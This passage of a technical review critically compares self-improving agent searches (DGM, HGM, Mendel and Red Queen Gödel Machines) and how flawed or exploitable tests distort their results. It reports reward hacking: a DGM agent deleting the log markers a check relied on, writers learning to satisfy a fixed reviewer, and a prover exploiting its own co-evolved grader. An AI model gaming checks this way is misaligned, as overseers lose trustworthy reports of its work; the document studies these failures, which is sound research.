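| DGM | 32 (53.3%) | 1,231 | 16 (27.1%) | 2,385 |
| HGM | 34 (56.7%) | 517 | 18 (30.5%) | 347 |

The paper gives only percentages. The Polyglot figures are impossible with 60 tasks but fit 59 exactly.

The HGM leads the DGM by two tasks on each benchmark. If the scores were independent, each near 55% on 60 tasks, the standard error of their difference would be about five tasks. Both agents attempted the same tasks, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but a two-task lead could still easily be due to chance.

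The search results also vary from run to run, and Wang and colleagues give one score per method. If the HGM and the DGM both varied as much as the DGM's three original Polyglot runs (a standard deviation of 2.3 points), the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 3.3 points. The HGM's lead on Polyglot is 3.4 points, so a gap that size could easily arise by chance. The three systems finish in the same order on both benchmarks, which is weak evidence that the differences are real.

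SICA's run on SWE-bench broke down after 360 evaluations because its prompts had become longer than the model could accept. SICA had gained six tasks by then, while the HGM gained ten with the full budget.

### What else changed between the systems

Even if the HGM's lead is real, the comparison can't show that the choice of parent caused it, because the HGM differs from the DGM in at least three other ways. It tests agents one task at a time, runs its steps asynchronously, and picks the final agent by a conservative percentile. Wang and colleagues picked the final agents of the DGM and SICA by average score instead.

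Testing one task at a time may matter most, because the budget limits evaluations but not modifications. With 800 evaluations, the HGM creates about 55 agents, while SICA, which tests each agent on 60 tasks, creates about 13. The DGM falls in between. The HGM therefore has several times as many chances as SICA to produce a good agent, and more attempts alone raise the expected best score. The HGM probably also spent more on modifications, which used the larger model.

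The HGM's saving in CPU-hours is much larger than its gain in score. The DGM used 2.4 times as many hours as the HGM on SWE-bench and 6.9 times as many on Polyglot. Asynchronous running is the obvious explanation, but other details of the programs must also have a large effect, because SICA tests in batches, as the DGM does, and needed only a quarter of the DGM's hours on Polyglot. These figures give no evidence that the saving came from the choice of parent.

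Wang and colleagues report no run that changes only one of these features. The most useful such run would choose parents with a draw based on each agent's own results instead of its clade's, and leave everything else in place. It would be simple to set up, because the HGM already uses that draw to choose which agent to test.

### The longer run and the transfer tests

The strongest evidence that the HGM finds better agents comes from a longer run of 8,000 evaluations on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The initial agent had only a tool for running commands, and each attempt could last up to five hours. The score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%, or from 266 tasks to 307. This gain is too large to be mostly noise, although the search chose its final agent using the same 500 tasks. At the time, 61.4% was higher than the score of any human-designed agent using GPT-5 mini on the public leaderboard.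 The result supports the HGM as a whole but not its rule for choosing parents specifically, because neither the DGM nor SICA had a run of this length for comparison.

Wang and colleagues then tested the resulting agent on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks of which 93 are also in SWE-bench Verified. The comparison with human design uses SWE-agent, the best officially checked system on that leaderboard. These are the results on the 207 tasks that the search had not used:

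| Agent | Model | Tasks passed (of 207) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial agent | GPT-5 mini | 72 (34.8%) |
| SWE-agent | GPT-5 mini | 82 (39.6%) |
| HGM's agent | GPT-5 mini | 83 (40.1%) |
| SWE-agent | Claude 4 Sonnet | 100 (48.3%) |
| HGM's agent | GPT-5 | 101 (48.8%) |

The one-task lead over SWE-agent supports the claim that the scaffold found by the search is roughly as good as a human-designed one, but not that it is better. The comparison with Claude 4 Sonnet is even weaker evidence because both the model and the scaffold differ. The gain of 11 tasks over the initial agent is more interesting because it is evidence that the search found changes that help on new tasks, but it is only slightly larger than its standard error if we treat the two scores as independent.

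On SWE-bench-Live, a more recent benchmark, HGM's agent scored 27.0% with GPT-5.1 Codex mini, compared with 24.7% for the previous leader. The benchmark's recency makes it less likely that the agent merely benefited from tasks in the model's training data, but the comparison is again with other people's agents, not with another search rule.

### What the DGM's own tests add

Zhang and colleagues tested the archive and the choice of parent separately from the rest of the DGM. Without the archive, every modification started from the newest agent, and the system made much less progress than the full DGM. Other ways of choosing parents from the archive also did worse than the DGM's formula.

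The result without an archive is easy to explain because the search then can't undo a bad modification, as in STOP. This is a good reason to keep old agents, as both the DGM and the HGM do, but it doesn't show which agents the search should return to.

The tests of other parent rules address this question more directly. But Zhang and colleagues compared the DGM's formula with simpler rules, none of which used the results of an agent's descendants. The tests support spreading expansions over the archive, which the HGM also does by Thompson sampling. It remains open whether the search should then judge an agent by its clade.

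### Better evidence for each modification

The Mendel Gödel Machine (MGM) keeps the HGM's rules for expansion and evaluation but changes the evidence an agent receives when it modifies itself. Liu and colleagues argue that earlier systems use their archives mainly to rank agents, although the archives also record how each agent attempted every task it was given.

The MGM has three kinds of modification:

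- In clonal mutation, the agent studies one of its own failed attempts, as in the HGM.
- In reaction-norm mutation, it compares its attempts at two different tasks, at least one of them a failure, and looks for a pattern. If it stops before running the tests in both, the fault is probably in its general procedure.
- In cross-lineage hybridisation, it compares its attempt at a task with that of an agent from another line and adapts what worked, without copying the other agent's code.

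When all three are possible, the MGM uses clonal mutation 10% of the time and each of the other two 45% of the time. None requires extra test runs, because the archive already contains the attempts.

Liu and colleagues give an example of hybridisation in which two agents failed the same JavaScript exercise. A descendant of one agent solved it after learning to treat tests as an exact specification, including function names and the wording of error messages. A later agent in that line served as the reference for an agent in another line, and the second agent's child also solved the exercise. Without hybridisation, a clade-based search would have had to discover this habit separately in the second line.

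Hybridisation also changes the choice of parent. The MGM keeps the HGM's clade-based draw, but the agent drawn isn't always the parent. The program finds a second agent that attempted the same task. If the drawn agent solved the task and the second agent failed, the program edits the second agent and attaches the child to the second agent's line.

In the main experiment, both systems used the same model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and each made 24 modifications and ran 200 evaluations. This controls for the number of attempts, unlike the comparison of the HGM with the DGM.

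| | SWE-bench (of 60) | Polyglot (of 59) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial agent | 41 (68.3%) | 30 (50.8%) |
| HGM | 44 (73.3%) | 46 (77.9%) |
| MGM | 47 (78.3%) | 55 (93.2%) |

The nine-task lead on Polyglot is much larger than the HGM's lead over the DGM, but the three-task lead on SWE-bench could easily be noise. Liu and colleagues report that the Polyglot score rose from 50.8% to 93.3%, but the first score comes from the small sample and the second from the full benchmark, where the final agent solved 210 of 225 tasks. Mixing the two hardly matters here, because the score on the small sample rose to 93.2%.

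The model matters far more than how the parent is chosen. HGM's final Polyglot score was 30.5% in Wang and colleagues' experiment and 77.9% in this one, though the search method was nearly the same. Comparing scores across the two papers therefore can't show which search is better.

### Whether both new kinds of modification help

To find out which part of the MGM was responsible, Liu and colleagues removed each new kind of modification in turn.

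| Kinds of modification in use | Polyglot tasks passed (of 59) |
| --- | --- |
| Clonal only (HGM) | 46 |
| Clonal and hybridisation | 47 |
| Clonal and reaction-norm | 44 |
| All three (MGM) | 55 |

The MGM paper concludes that both additions contribute and that hybridisation matters more. But with hybridisation alone, the system solved only one more task than the HGM, and with reaction-norm mutation alone it solved two fewer. With both, it solved nine more. Each addition may need the other to work well, but it is at least as likely that results vary by several tasks from run to run and that the full MGM had a good run.

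The choice of final agent adds to this uncertainty. In the run without hybridisation, the winning agent had passed 88% of 16 tests when the search chose it, and later scored 74.6% on the full sample. The HGM's winner had passed 71% of 14 tests and later scored 77.9%. With so few tests, the ranking of the four versions depends partly on chance in the choice of each final agent. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the cost of the experiments limited the number of independent runs.

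Tests on new tasks support the MGM more clearly. Liu and colleagues took the agents evolved on Polyglot and ran them on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which has harder repairs in large projects, and 60 from SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages.

| Agent evolved on Polyglot | SWE-bench Pro (of 60) | SWE-bench Multilingual (of 60) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial agent | 10 | 25 |
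| HGM | 8 | 26 |
| MGM | 16 | 33 |

The HGM's agent had gained 16 tasks on Polyglot but did no better than the initial agent on these benchmarks. The MGM's agent gained six tasks on one and eight on the other, which suggests that its changes were more general. However, each row describes a single agent from a single search.

The agents evolved on SWE-bench also transferred to two DeepSeek models. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the initial agent passed 27 of the 60 tasks, the HGM's agent 42 and the MGM's 45. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the numbers were 30, 36 and 40. The MGM's agent kept a lead of three or four tasks under three models. That makes it more likely that this agent is really better than the HGM's, but it does not show that another run of both searches would produce the same order.

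Liu and colleagues also repeated the SWE-bench experiment with Qwen3-Coder-Next, a larger model specialised in coding but weaker at general reasoning. The initial agent passed 20 tasks, the HGM's agent 24 and the MGM's 25. The researchers see the low final scores as evidence that self-modification depends on diagnosing failures and not only on writing code. The idea is plausible, but the results give it little support, because the gains over the initial agent were four and five tasks, about the same as the three and six with the other model.

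### What the simulation assumes

Liu and colleagues also simulated the three searches 100 times for each setting, far more often than anyone could run the real ones. The simulation uses their model of right and wrong parts, in which each agent has 100 parts and each task depends on five of them. An agent with ten wrong parts passes about 59% of tasks, and one with 80 wrong parts passes almost none.

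In clonal mutation, a faulty part that the agent examines has a 25% chance of repair, and a correct part has a 5% chance of damage. For the two new kinds of modification, the simulation multiplies the chance of repair by a factor ρ, which ranges from 1 to 2. When ρ is above 1, the MGM finishes closer to a perfect agent than the HGM and the DGM do. In the null case, where ρ is 1, the MGM loses this advantage and behaves much like the HGM.

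The null case shows that the MGM's simulated advantage doesn't come from some other difference in the program. But because ρ is an input, the simulation can only show what would follow if comparisons led to better repairs, not whether they do.

The results are also very sensitive to ρ. Suppose a modification examines the five parts behind a failed task and only one of them is faulty. With ρ = 1, the expected net improvement is 0.25 − 4 × 0.05 = 0.05 parts. With ρ = 2, it is 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 parts, six times as much. If damage to working parts is common, a moderate improvement in diagnosis can therefore greatly change the final agent.

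The simulation leaves out differences in how well agents modify themselves, which matter most for the question of parent choice. The chances of repair and damage are the same for every agent, so no agent ever becomes better at modifying itself, and a change like Y would have no later value. The best guide to an agent's prospects is the number of faults it has left, which its true pass rate measures directly. Pooling a clade's results might still reduce noise in the simulation, but it could not reveal any metaproductivity that the true pass rate misses.

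### Making a group the parent

Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Evolving Agents*, change both the parent and the evidence. Their search picks two agents and gives them the same material: the earlier changes to each agent's code, an attempt by each agent at a task it failed, the logs and the results. Each agent then produces one child. Weng and colleagues argue that in a tree, useful discoveries in one branch are often lost because agents in other branches never see them.

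Their rule ranks agents by

score(i) = α_i · √nov(i),

where α_i is the agent's pass rate and nov(i) is its average distance from the four agents most like it. The distance between two agents depends on which tasks each one solves. It is 0 if they solve exactly the same tasks and 1 if they have no solved task in common. The search always takes the two agents with the highest scores.

Novelty can outweigh a large difference in pass rate, although Weng and colleagues describe its influence as mild. An agent that passes 50% of tasks with a novelty of 0.04 scores 0.10, while one that passes 30% with a novelty of 0.16 scores 0.12. The measure can also make a weak agent look novel. If one agent solves 30 tasks and another solves only 15 of those, the distance between them is 1 − √(15/30) = 0.29, even though the weaker agent solves no new tasks.

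Weng and colleagues compared this search with their own implementation of the DGM, which they ran for twice as many iterations so that both methods produced the same number of agents. Both methods switched from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the last third of the SWE-bench run and the last half of the Polyglot run. The group search scored 71.0% on SWE-bench, compared with 56.7% for the DGM, and 88.3% on Polyglot, compared with 68.3%.

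The Polyglot scores are consistent with solving 53 and 41 of 60 tasks, a difference that would be hard to attribute to the choice of tasks. The SWE-bench scores are less clear. Weng and colleagues tested their leading agents on all 500 tasks, but no whole number of tasks out of 500 gives 56.7%, while 34 out of 60 rounds to it. The two scores may therefore come from different sets of tasks, or one may be an average.

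Not all of the rise from the initial scores of 20.0% and 38.2% should count as self-improvement, because the later agents used a stronger model. The comparison with the DGM avoids this problem, but it can't separate the effect of the new parent rule from that of the shared evidence. The parent rule is deterministic and in that respect closer to SICA's than to the DGM's random draw, so it probably doesn't explain most of the gain. Shared evidence seems the better explanation, particularly because the group search needed only 1.4 iterations on average to repair faults in an agent's framework, compared with five for the DGM version.

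Live-SWE-agent, a 2025 system by Chunqiu Steven Xia and colleagues, edits its scaffold while solving a task, with no archive and no search over lines of descent, so it never chooses a parent. Any gain must come from the model's ability to identify what the current task requires. If run with the same model and spending per task as the other systems, it would be a useful baseline for showing how much of their improvement requires a search.

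### Comparing rules on the same agents

*Beneath the Surface* (2026) directly compares the parent-selection rules of three systems, HyperAgents, A-Evolve and GEPA, by applying them to the same four pools of four parents. It also produces modified versions of every parent by a common procedure and measures their average improvement. In all four pools, the parent with the highest test score differed from the one with the largest average improvement. In at least some cases, the three systems' rules found the best parent less often than a random choice would.

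This is the right kind of experiment, but four pools is a very small sample. If scores were unrelated to improvement, there would still be about a 32% chance that the top scorer was not the best parent in any of the four pools. Like the gain measure in *Hyperagents*, this experiment's measure disadvantages parents with high or lucky scores. When the goal is the best final agent, it may be reasonable to choose a parent at 60% whose children gain two points over a parent at 30% whose children gain ten.

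*Dream-RSI* (2026) uses finished searches to compare rules for choosing which attempts to continue, which takes much less computation than running new searches. It records the tree of attempts from a real search and treats it as a replay world. Another rule then starts at the root of the same tree, and when it chooses an attempt to continue, the program reveals the stored result instead of producing a new one. An agent repeatedly rewrites the rule and checks every version in all the stored trees.

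The same method could compare how SICA, the DGM and the HGM choose parents, using recorded trees of agents. Replaying a tree needs no new calls to a model, so one could repeat the comparison thousands of times. But a tree contains only the children that the original search produced. If the HGM expanded Y once and another rule would have expanded it five times, the other four children are missing from the record. Trees from a search that chose parents at random would be fairer, because none of the three rules would have affected which lines grew long.

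A clean test of HGM's main idea would run new searches that differ only in how they choose parents. Every run would start from the same agent and use the same models, modification method, number of modifications and evaluations, and rule for picking the final agent. One group of runs would choose parents by pooled pass rate, another by each agent's own pass rate, and a third at random. The random group would show whether either pass-rate rule helps at all, since the two could perform equally well because neither has any effect.

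The number of runs needed depends on how much their scores vary. If the standard deviation between runs is 2.3 points, as in the DGM's three Polyglot runs, about eight runs per rule would give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3.3 points at the 5% significance level. With a standard deviation of 4 points, it would take about 23 runs per rule. Wang and colleagues spent about $5,000 on their experiments with all three methods, so eight runs per rule at their smaller scale would probably cost no more than the DGM's original SWE-bench run.

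## What the estimates are worth when the test is flawed, exhausted or replaced

Every rule for choosing what to build on, from STOP's meta-utility to the HGM's pooled pass rate, relies on test results. If the test gives wrong results, the estimate of later value is wrong too, and the search builds on the wrong agent.

### Scores that rose without an improvement

In an early version of the parity task, Zelikman and colleagues measured accuracy by counting the predictions that matched the true labels and dividing by the number of labels. Some code returned its predictions in an array of the wrong shape, which caused no error but gave a reported accuracy of over 1,000%. This probably happened because numpy, Python's library for numerical arrays, compares a column with a row by checking every entry of one against every entry of the other. With 20 test strings, this makes 400 comparisons instead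 of 20. Random guesses match in about half of them, and dividing 200 matches by 20 labels gives an accuracy of 1,000%.

An error this large would dominate the meta-utility. An improver that returned one program scored at 1,000% and four at 60% would average (10 + 4 × 0.6)/5 = 2.48, although a valid average cannot exceed 1. STOP would have kept that improver and used it to write the next one. A bug that added only five percentage points would be harder to notice and could easily have stayed in the experiment. Programs could also score higher by ignoring resource limits that were not strictly enforced.

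In one run of the DGM, an agent got the top score by cheating. Zhang and colleagues had changed the system's goal to stopping Claude 3.5 Sonnet from inventing tool calls and their results as plain text. The score, from 0 to 2, relied on markers that the agent's code wrote to the log whenever it really used a tool. The agent scored 2.0 by removing the markers, against its instructions, so the check detected no invented tool calls although the fault remained. The next-best agent partly fixed the fault and scored 1.67. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents because this kind of cheating was more common when agents could see it.

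### An error that descendants inherit

Pooling results over a clade reduces random error, but it doesn't remove an error that the whole clade shares. One can write an agent's observed pass rate as

observed pass rate = true pass rate + b + random error,

where b is what the agent gains by exploiting a fault in the test. The random errors of different agents are partly independent, so they tend to cancel out in an average. But if b comes from a change to the code, as with the missing markers, every descendant inherits it until a later modification happens to undo it. The average then contains b in full.

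Suppose the agents in one clade have a true pass rate of 40% but score 50% because of such a fault, while those in another clade score 45% without any help from it. The table shows how often HGM's random draw would favour the first clade at the start of a run, when τ is 1.

| Results in each clade | Standard error of each pooled rate | Chance that the draw favours the flawed clade |
| --- | --- | --- |
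| 15 | 13 points | 60% |
| 60 | 6.5 points | 71% |
| 600 | 2 points | 96% |

When a test is flawed, running more of it reduces the uncertainty around a wrong estimate. The cautious percentile that the HGM uses for its final choice doesn't correct this, because it accounts for having too few tests but not for flawed ones.

The DGM and SICA have the same weakness, because a child that inherits the fault gets an inflated score. With clade statistics, the child's inflated results also raise the estimates of all its ancestors.

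### The defects of SWE-bench Verified

Zhang and colleagues chose SWE-bench Verified because they believed all its tasks were solvable. An audit that OpenAI published in February 2026 contradicts this. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed, out of the benchmark's 500, and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%) had tests that reject correct solutions, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026 on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

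The 82 problems are 16.4% of the benchmark. If every agent fails them, the agents keep the same order but the differences between their scores shrink. Two agents that pass 60% and 50% of the sound tasks would score about 50% and 42% overall. About one evaluation in six would then give no information about which agent is better. That would be about 1,300 of the 8,000 evaluations in the HGM's run, if the search drew tasks evenly.

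The flawed tests may do more harm to the modifications themselves. The DGM and the HGM usually base a modification on a failed attempt, but on a flawed task the attempt may have been correct, so the modification would try to fix a problem that doesn't exist. Flawed tasks make up a larger share of failures as agents improve, because better agents solve more of the sound tasks. In the HGM's long run, the initial agent failed 234 tasks and the final one failed 193. If both failed all 82 flawed tasks, these made up 35% of the initial agent's failures and 42% of the final agent's.

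Training data creates an error that pooling can't remove. Some tests might reject any repair that differs from the project's actual repair in a detail the issue never mentions, but a model that recalls the actual repair from training could still pass. A scaffold that happens to get the model to recall such repairs would score higher without being better at repairing software, and its descendants would inherit the advantage.

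These defects also affect the final score when a search chooses its agent on the same tasks it uses for that score, as HGM's long run did. Testing the chosen agent on new tasks removes the part of the gain that came from luck, but not any part that came from exploiting a fault the new tasks share. Removing that part requires a test with a different origin.

Wang and colleagues tested their agent on the newer SWE-bench-Live, where it narrowly beat the previous leader. This is modest evidence that the finished scaffold doesn't depend on remembered answers. However, newer tasks can still have bad tests, and the result doesn't show how much the search improved the starting agent.

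Zhang and colleagues' transfer tests address that last question more directly. The DGM's best SWE-bench agent scored 28.9% on Polyglot, where the initial agent scored 14.2% and the agent evolved on Polyglot itself scored 30.7%. The two benchmarks have different tasks and tests, so a gain this large can't have come mainly from faults in SWE-bench. Transfer in the other direction was much weaker, with the best Polyglot agent scoring 24.5% on SWE-bench, up from the initial agent's 20.0%.

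### When a test no longer separates the agents

A sound test also stops being useful once most agents pass it. The Mendel Gödel Machine's final agent solved 210 of the 225 Polyglot tasks, so any better agent could show its advantage on only 15 tasks. Cambridge Machine Learning Systems Lab reports that its long searches stalled under a fixed evaluation because every candidate looked about equally good. Clade statistics can't help at this point, because if all agents pass nearly every task, all clades do too.

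The problem is worse for work that no program can check, such as a scientific paper. The search then has to use a model as the judge, and agents can learn to satisfy that judge. In one experiment at the Lab, a system wrote papers for a fixed reviewer, which by the end accepted all 75 of the system's validation papers. The human-written papers used for comparison had an acceptance rate of 50%.

### Replacing the evaluator: the Red Queen Gödel Machine

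*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, first released June 2026) lets the evaluator change during the search. The paper comes from the same group as the Lab's post. Its name refers to the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, that species adapt to competitors that are themselves evolving.

The Red Queen Gödel Machine (RQGM) keeps most of the HGM's search. Each member of its archive is a workspace that holds an agent for the task, an evaluator that judges such work, and a meta agent that can edit everything in the workspace. A workspace for coding, for example, contains a coder and a code reviewer. The search runs in periods called epochs:

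1. At the start of an epoch, the program freezes one evaluator, which judges all the work that needs a judge until the epoch ends.
2. Meanwhile the search produces new evaluators and scores them on the "anchor", a fixed set of examples with known answers that the program keeps out of the meta agent's view. For paper review, these are real papers with their accept or reject decisions.
3. At the next checkpoint, the program compares the frozen evaluator with its challengers. It uses the fifth percentile of each one's likely accuracy on the anchor, and a challenger has to score strictly higher to take over.
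4. If the evaluator changes, the program erases every result that depended on the old one and recalculates the clade statistics. Results from ordinary software tests stay.

Suppose a lenient reviewer accepted 30 of agent P's 40 papers, and the stricter reviewer that replaced it accepts 3 of P's next 10 and 5 of the first 10 from a new agent, Q. If the old results still count, P's acceptance rate is 33/50, or 66%, and P ranks above Q, whose rate is 50%. Without them, P's rate is 30% and Q ranks higher. In a control run that kept the old results, changing the evaluator hardly altered the ranking of the agents, with a rank correlation of at least 0.90 before and after the change.

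Erasing results means that the search has to collect them again, so frequent replacement would be expensive. Iacob and colleagues place the checkpoints at evaluations 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. A checkpoint at evaluation c can require at most c old results to be scored again, so for a budget of B evaluations the total is at most

1 + 2 + 4 + … + B < 2B.

Replacing the test after every evaluation could require 1 + 2 + 3 + … + B results for a budget of B evaluations, a total that grows with the square of B. For the usual budget of 12,288 evaluations, this limit is about 75 million results, and the other is about 16,000. In practice, the program rescores an old agent only when the search returns to it, and reuses the agent's saved work where possible.

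Iacob and colleagues prove that if scores on the anchor were exact, every new evaluator would be better, by that measure, than the one it replaced. If the estimated scores may be wrong by up to η, the new evaluator can be up to 2η worse than the old one. With a small anchor, a worse evaluator can therefore replace a better one by chance.

The link to clade-metaproductivity (CMP) is weaker than in the HGM. Theorem 1 requires a fixed utility, so it applies only within one epoch. But CMP concerns the agent the search returns at the end, when a different evaluator may be in place. In an early epoch, the pooled rate measures success under the current evaluator, and the final one may not exist yet. A line of agents that adapts well to the first evaluator may therefore have little value under the fourth.

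### Results in coding

The baseline in these experiments, HGM-H, runs *Hyperagents* with the HGM's search and keeps the evaluator fixed. On 166 Polyglot tasks that neither search had used, the RQGM's agent scored 71.7% and the baseline's 69.9%, a difference of three tasks. The RQGM used 1.35 to 1.72 times fewer tokens to find its agent, depending on which of its two best agents one counts. (A token is a unit of text, roughly a short word, and providers charge for models by the token.) The Lab's post attributes the saving to the reviewer, which can judge a patch with one model call, whereas a new coding attempt takes many.

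The three-task lead could easily be chance. The saving in tokens is larger, but it also comes from one run of each method. It is based on the tokens spent until each search first found its best agent, which depends partly on luck.

A later version of the paper adds an experiment on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, using GPT-6 Astra. There were only 28 held-out tasks, of which the RQGM's agent passed 23 (82.1%) and the baseline's passed 21 (75.0%). In this experiment the RQGM used more tokens than the baseline to reach its best agent, 587 million against 429 million, although the baseline found no better agent in the rest of its run.

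The reviewer's judgements are also unlikely to have led to the better coder. Iacob and colleagues compared each reviewer's verdicts with the real test results. Every reviewer before the last accepted nearly every patch, including at least 82% of the failing ones, so their verdicts gave the search almost no information. The search had found its winning coder before the last reviewer took over. That reviewer rejected most failing patches, but also 65% of the correct ones.

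Work on the reviewer may also have produced ideas that improved the coder, regardless of how useful the reviewer's verdicts were. Of the accepted changes to the code, 83% affected parts that the coder and the reviewer share, or both roles at once. For coding, Iacob and colleagues don't separate this effect from the effect of the verdicts.

They report a replicated experiment that changed the test but kept the same judge. In reward design, the robot task from *Hyperagents*, they ran five searches on a fixed walking task and five with growing obstacles in the robot's path. They then tested the agents on jumping, which neither group had practised. All five searches with obstacles led to a robot that jumped, compared with three of the five without, and the average scores were 0.365 and 0.306. This favours changing the test, but even if the obstacles made no difference, both failures would fall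 in the fixed group about 22% of the time.

### Results in writing papers and proofs

The largest gains were in paper writing. Each system wrote 100 papers, and four automated reviewers judged them. "Adversarial" refers to the RQGM's own final reviewer.

| Writer | Search tokens | Sakana reviewer | DGM-based reviewer | HGM-H reviewer | Adversarial reviewer | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
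| HGM-H | 42.5 million | 1% | 12% | 64% | 10% | 21.8% |
| RQGM, similar budget | 44.6 million | 2% | 43% | 81% | 29% | 38.8% |
| RQGM, best found | 221.8 million | 5% | 40% | 86% | 31% | 40.5% |

The RQGM's mean acceptance rate was 1.78 times the baseline's at a similar cost, and its best writer's was 1.86 times the baseline's. The gain remains when the RQGM's own reviewer is excluded, with averages of 25.7% for the baseline and 42.0% for the RQGM at a similar cost. But the reviewers' acceptance rates for the same papers range from 2% to 81%, so their average is a weak measure of the papers' quality. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that no human expert read the papers.

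The adversarial reviewer is an attempt to correct a bias in the HGM-H reviewer, which accepted machine-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human ones. After replacing a reviewer, the RQGM collected the machine-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at about the same rate, roughly 30%, but its accuracy on human papers was 80%, against 88% for the HGM-H reviewer. Equal acceptance rates are the right target only if the two sets of papers are equally good, which nobody has established.

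The results in proof writing were mixed. Each system attempted 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, and three automated graders marked each proof from 0 to 7. IMO25 is a human-designed system for such problems.

| Prover | Search tokens | Mean score | At least 6 points | Full 7 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMO25 | – | 4.07 | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| HGM-H | 21.5 million | 3.73 | 51.7% | 45.0% |
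| RQGM, earlier agent | 37.9 million | 3.73 | 51.7% | 45.0% |
| RQGM, best found | 88.0 million | 4.33 | 61.7% | 48.3% |

The RQGM's best prover has the highest mean score, but the standard errors are about 0.4 points, and IMO25 produced more complete proofs. One of the three graders evolved in the same search as the RQGM's provers. Without that grader, the RQGM's best prover scores 4.03 and IMO25 scores 4.08.

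This prover seems to have partly learned to exploit errors in its own grader, though 20 problems provide only weak evidence. That grader gave full marks to 12 of the prover's 20 proofs, while the other two gave full marks to 8 and 9. For the other three provers, all the graders agreed on the number of complete proofs. The anchor can't fully prevent such exploitation, because it tests the grader on a fixed set of proofs that doesn't include the prover's new ones.

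In its post, the Lab describes all of these as early results from short runs and says it had not yet tested at scale whether the benefit grows over a longer series of evaluators. Iacob and colleagues also point out that the anchor limits the whole method. Evaluators can drift if its labels are noisy or biased, and even with good labels they learn only the distinctions that the labels contain. On DeepSWE, the code reviewer's labels came from the benchmark's own tests, so if a test rejected a correct patch, the search would reward reviewers for rejecting it too.

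### Properties that no test scores

The designer of a Gödel machine can include in its utility function any property that the axioms can express, such as never deleting a user's files. The proof behind each rewrite then has to account for that property, even if no test has revealed a problem. The proof doesn't cover properties that the designer left out.

A pass rate measures only what the tests check. Suppose a modification helps an agent pass one more task but also makes it mishandle files the tests don't check. The extra pass raises the agent's score and the pooled rate of every ancestor, but the mishandling doesn't affect any estimate. Even a perfect CMP oracle would not account for it, because Wang and colleagues define utility as performance on the evaluation tasks.

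The risk grows with each successive modification. If each one has a 5% chance of damaging some unscored property, and nothing favours repairing it, the chance of damage after 20 generations is 64%. Zhang and colleagues also warn that self-improvement could amplify misalignment over successive generations if benchmarks leave out properties such as safety and robustness. They suggest adding such properties to the evaluation, though an agent may then defeat the new check, as one agent did by removing the markers a check relied on.
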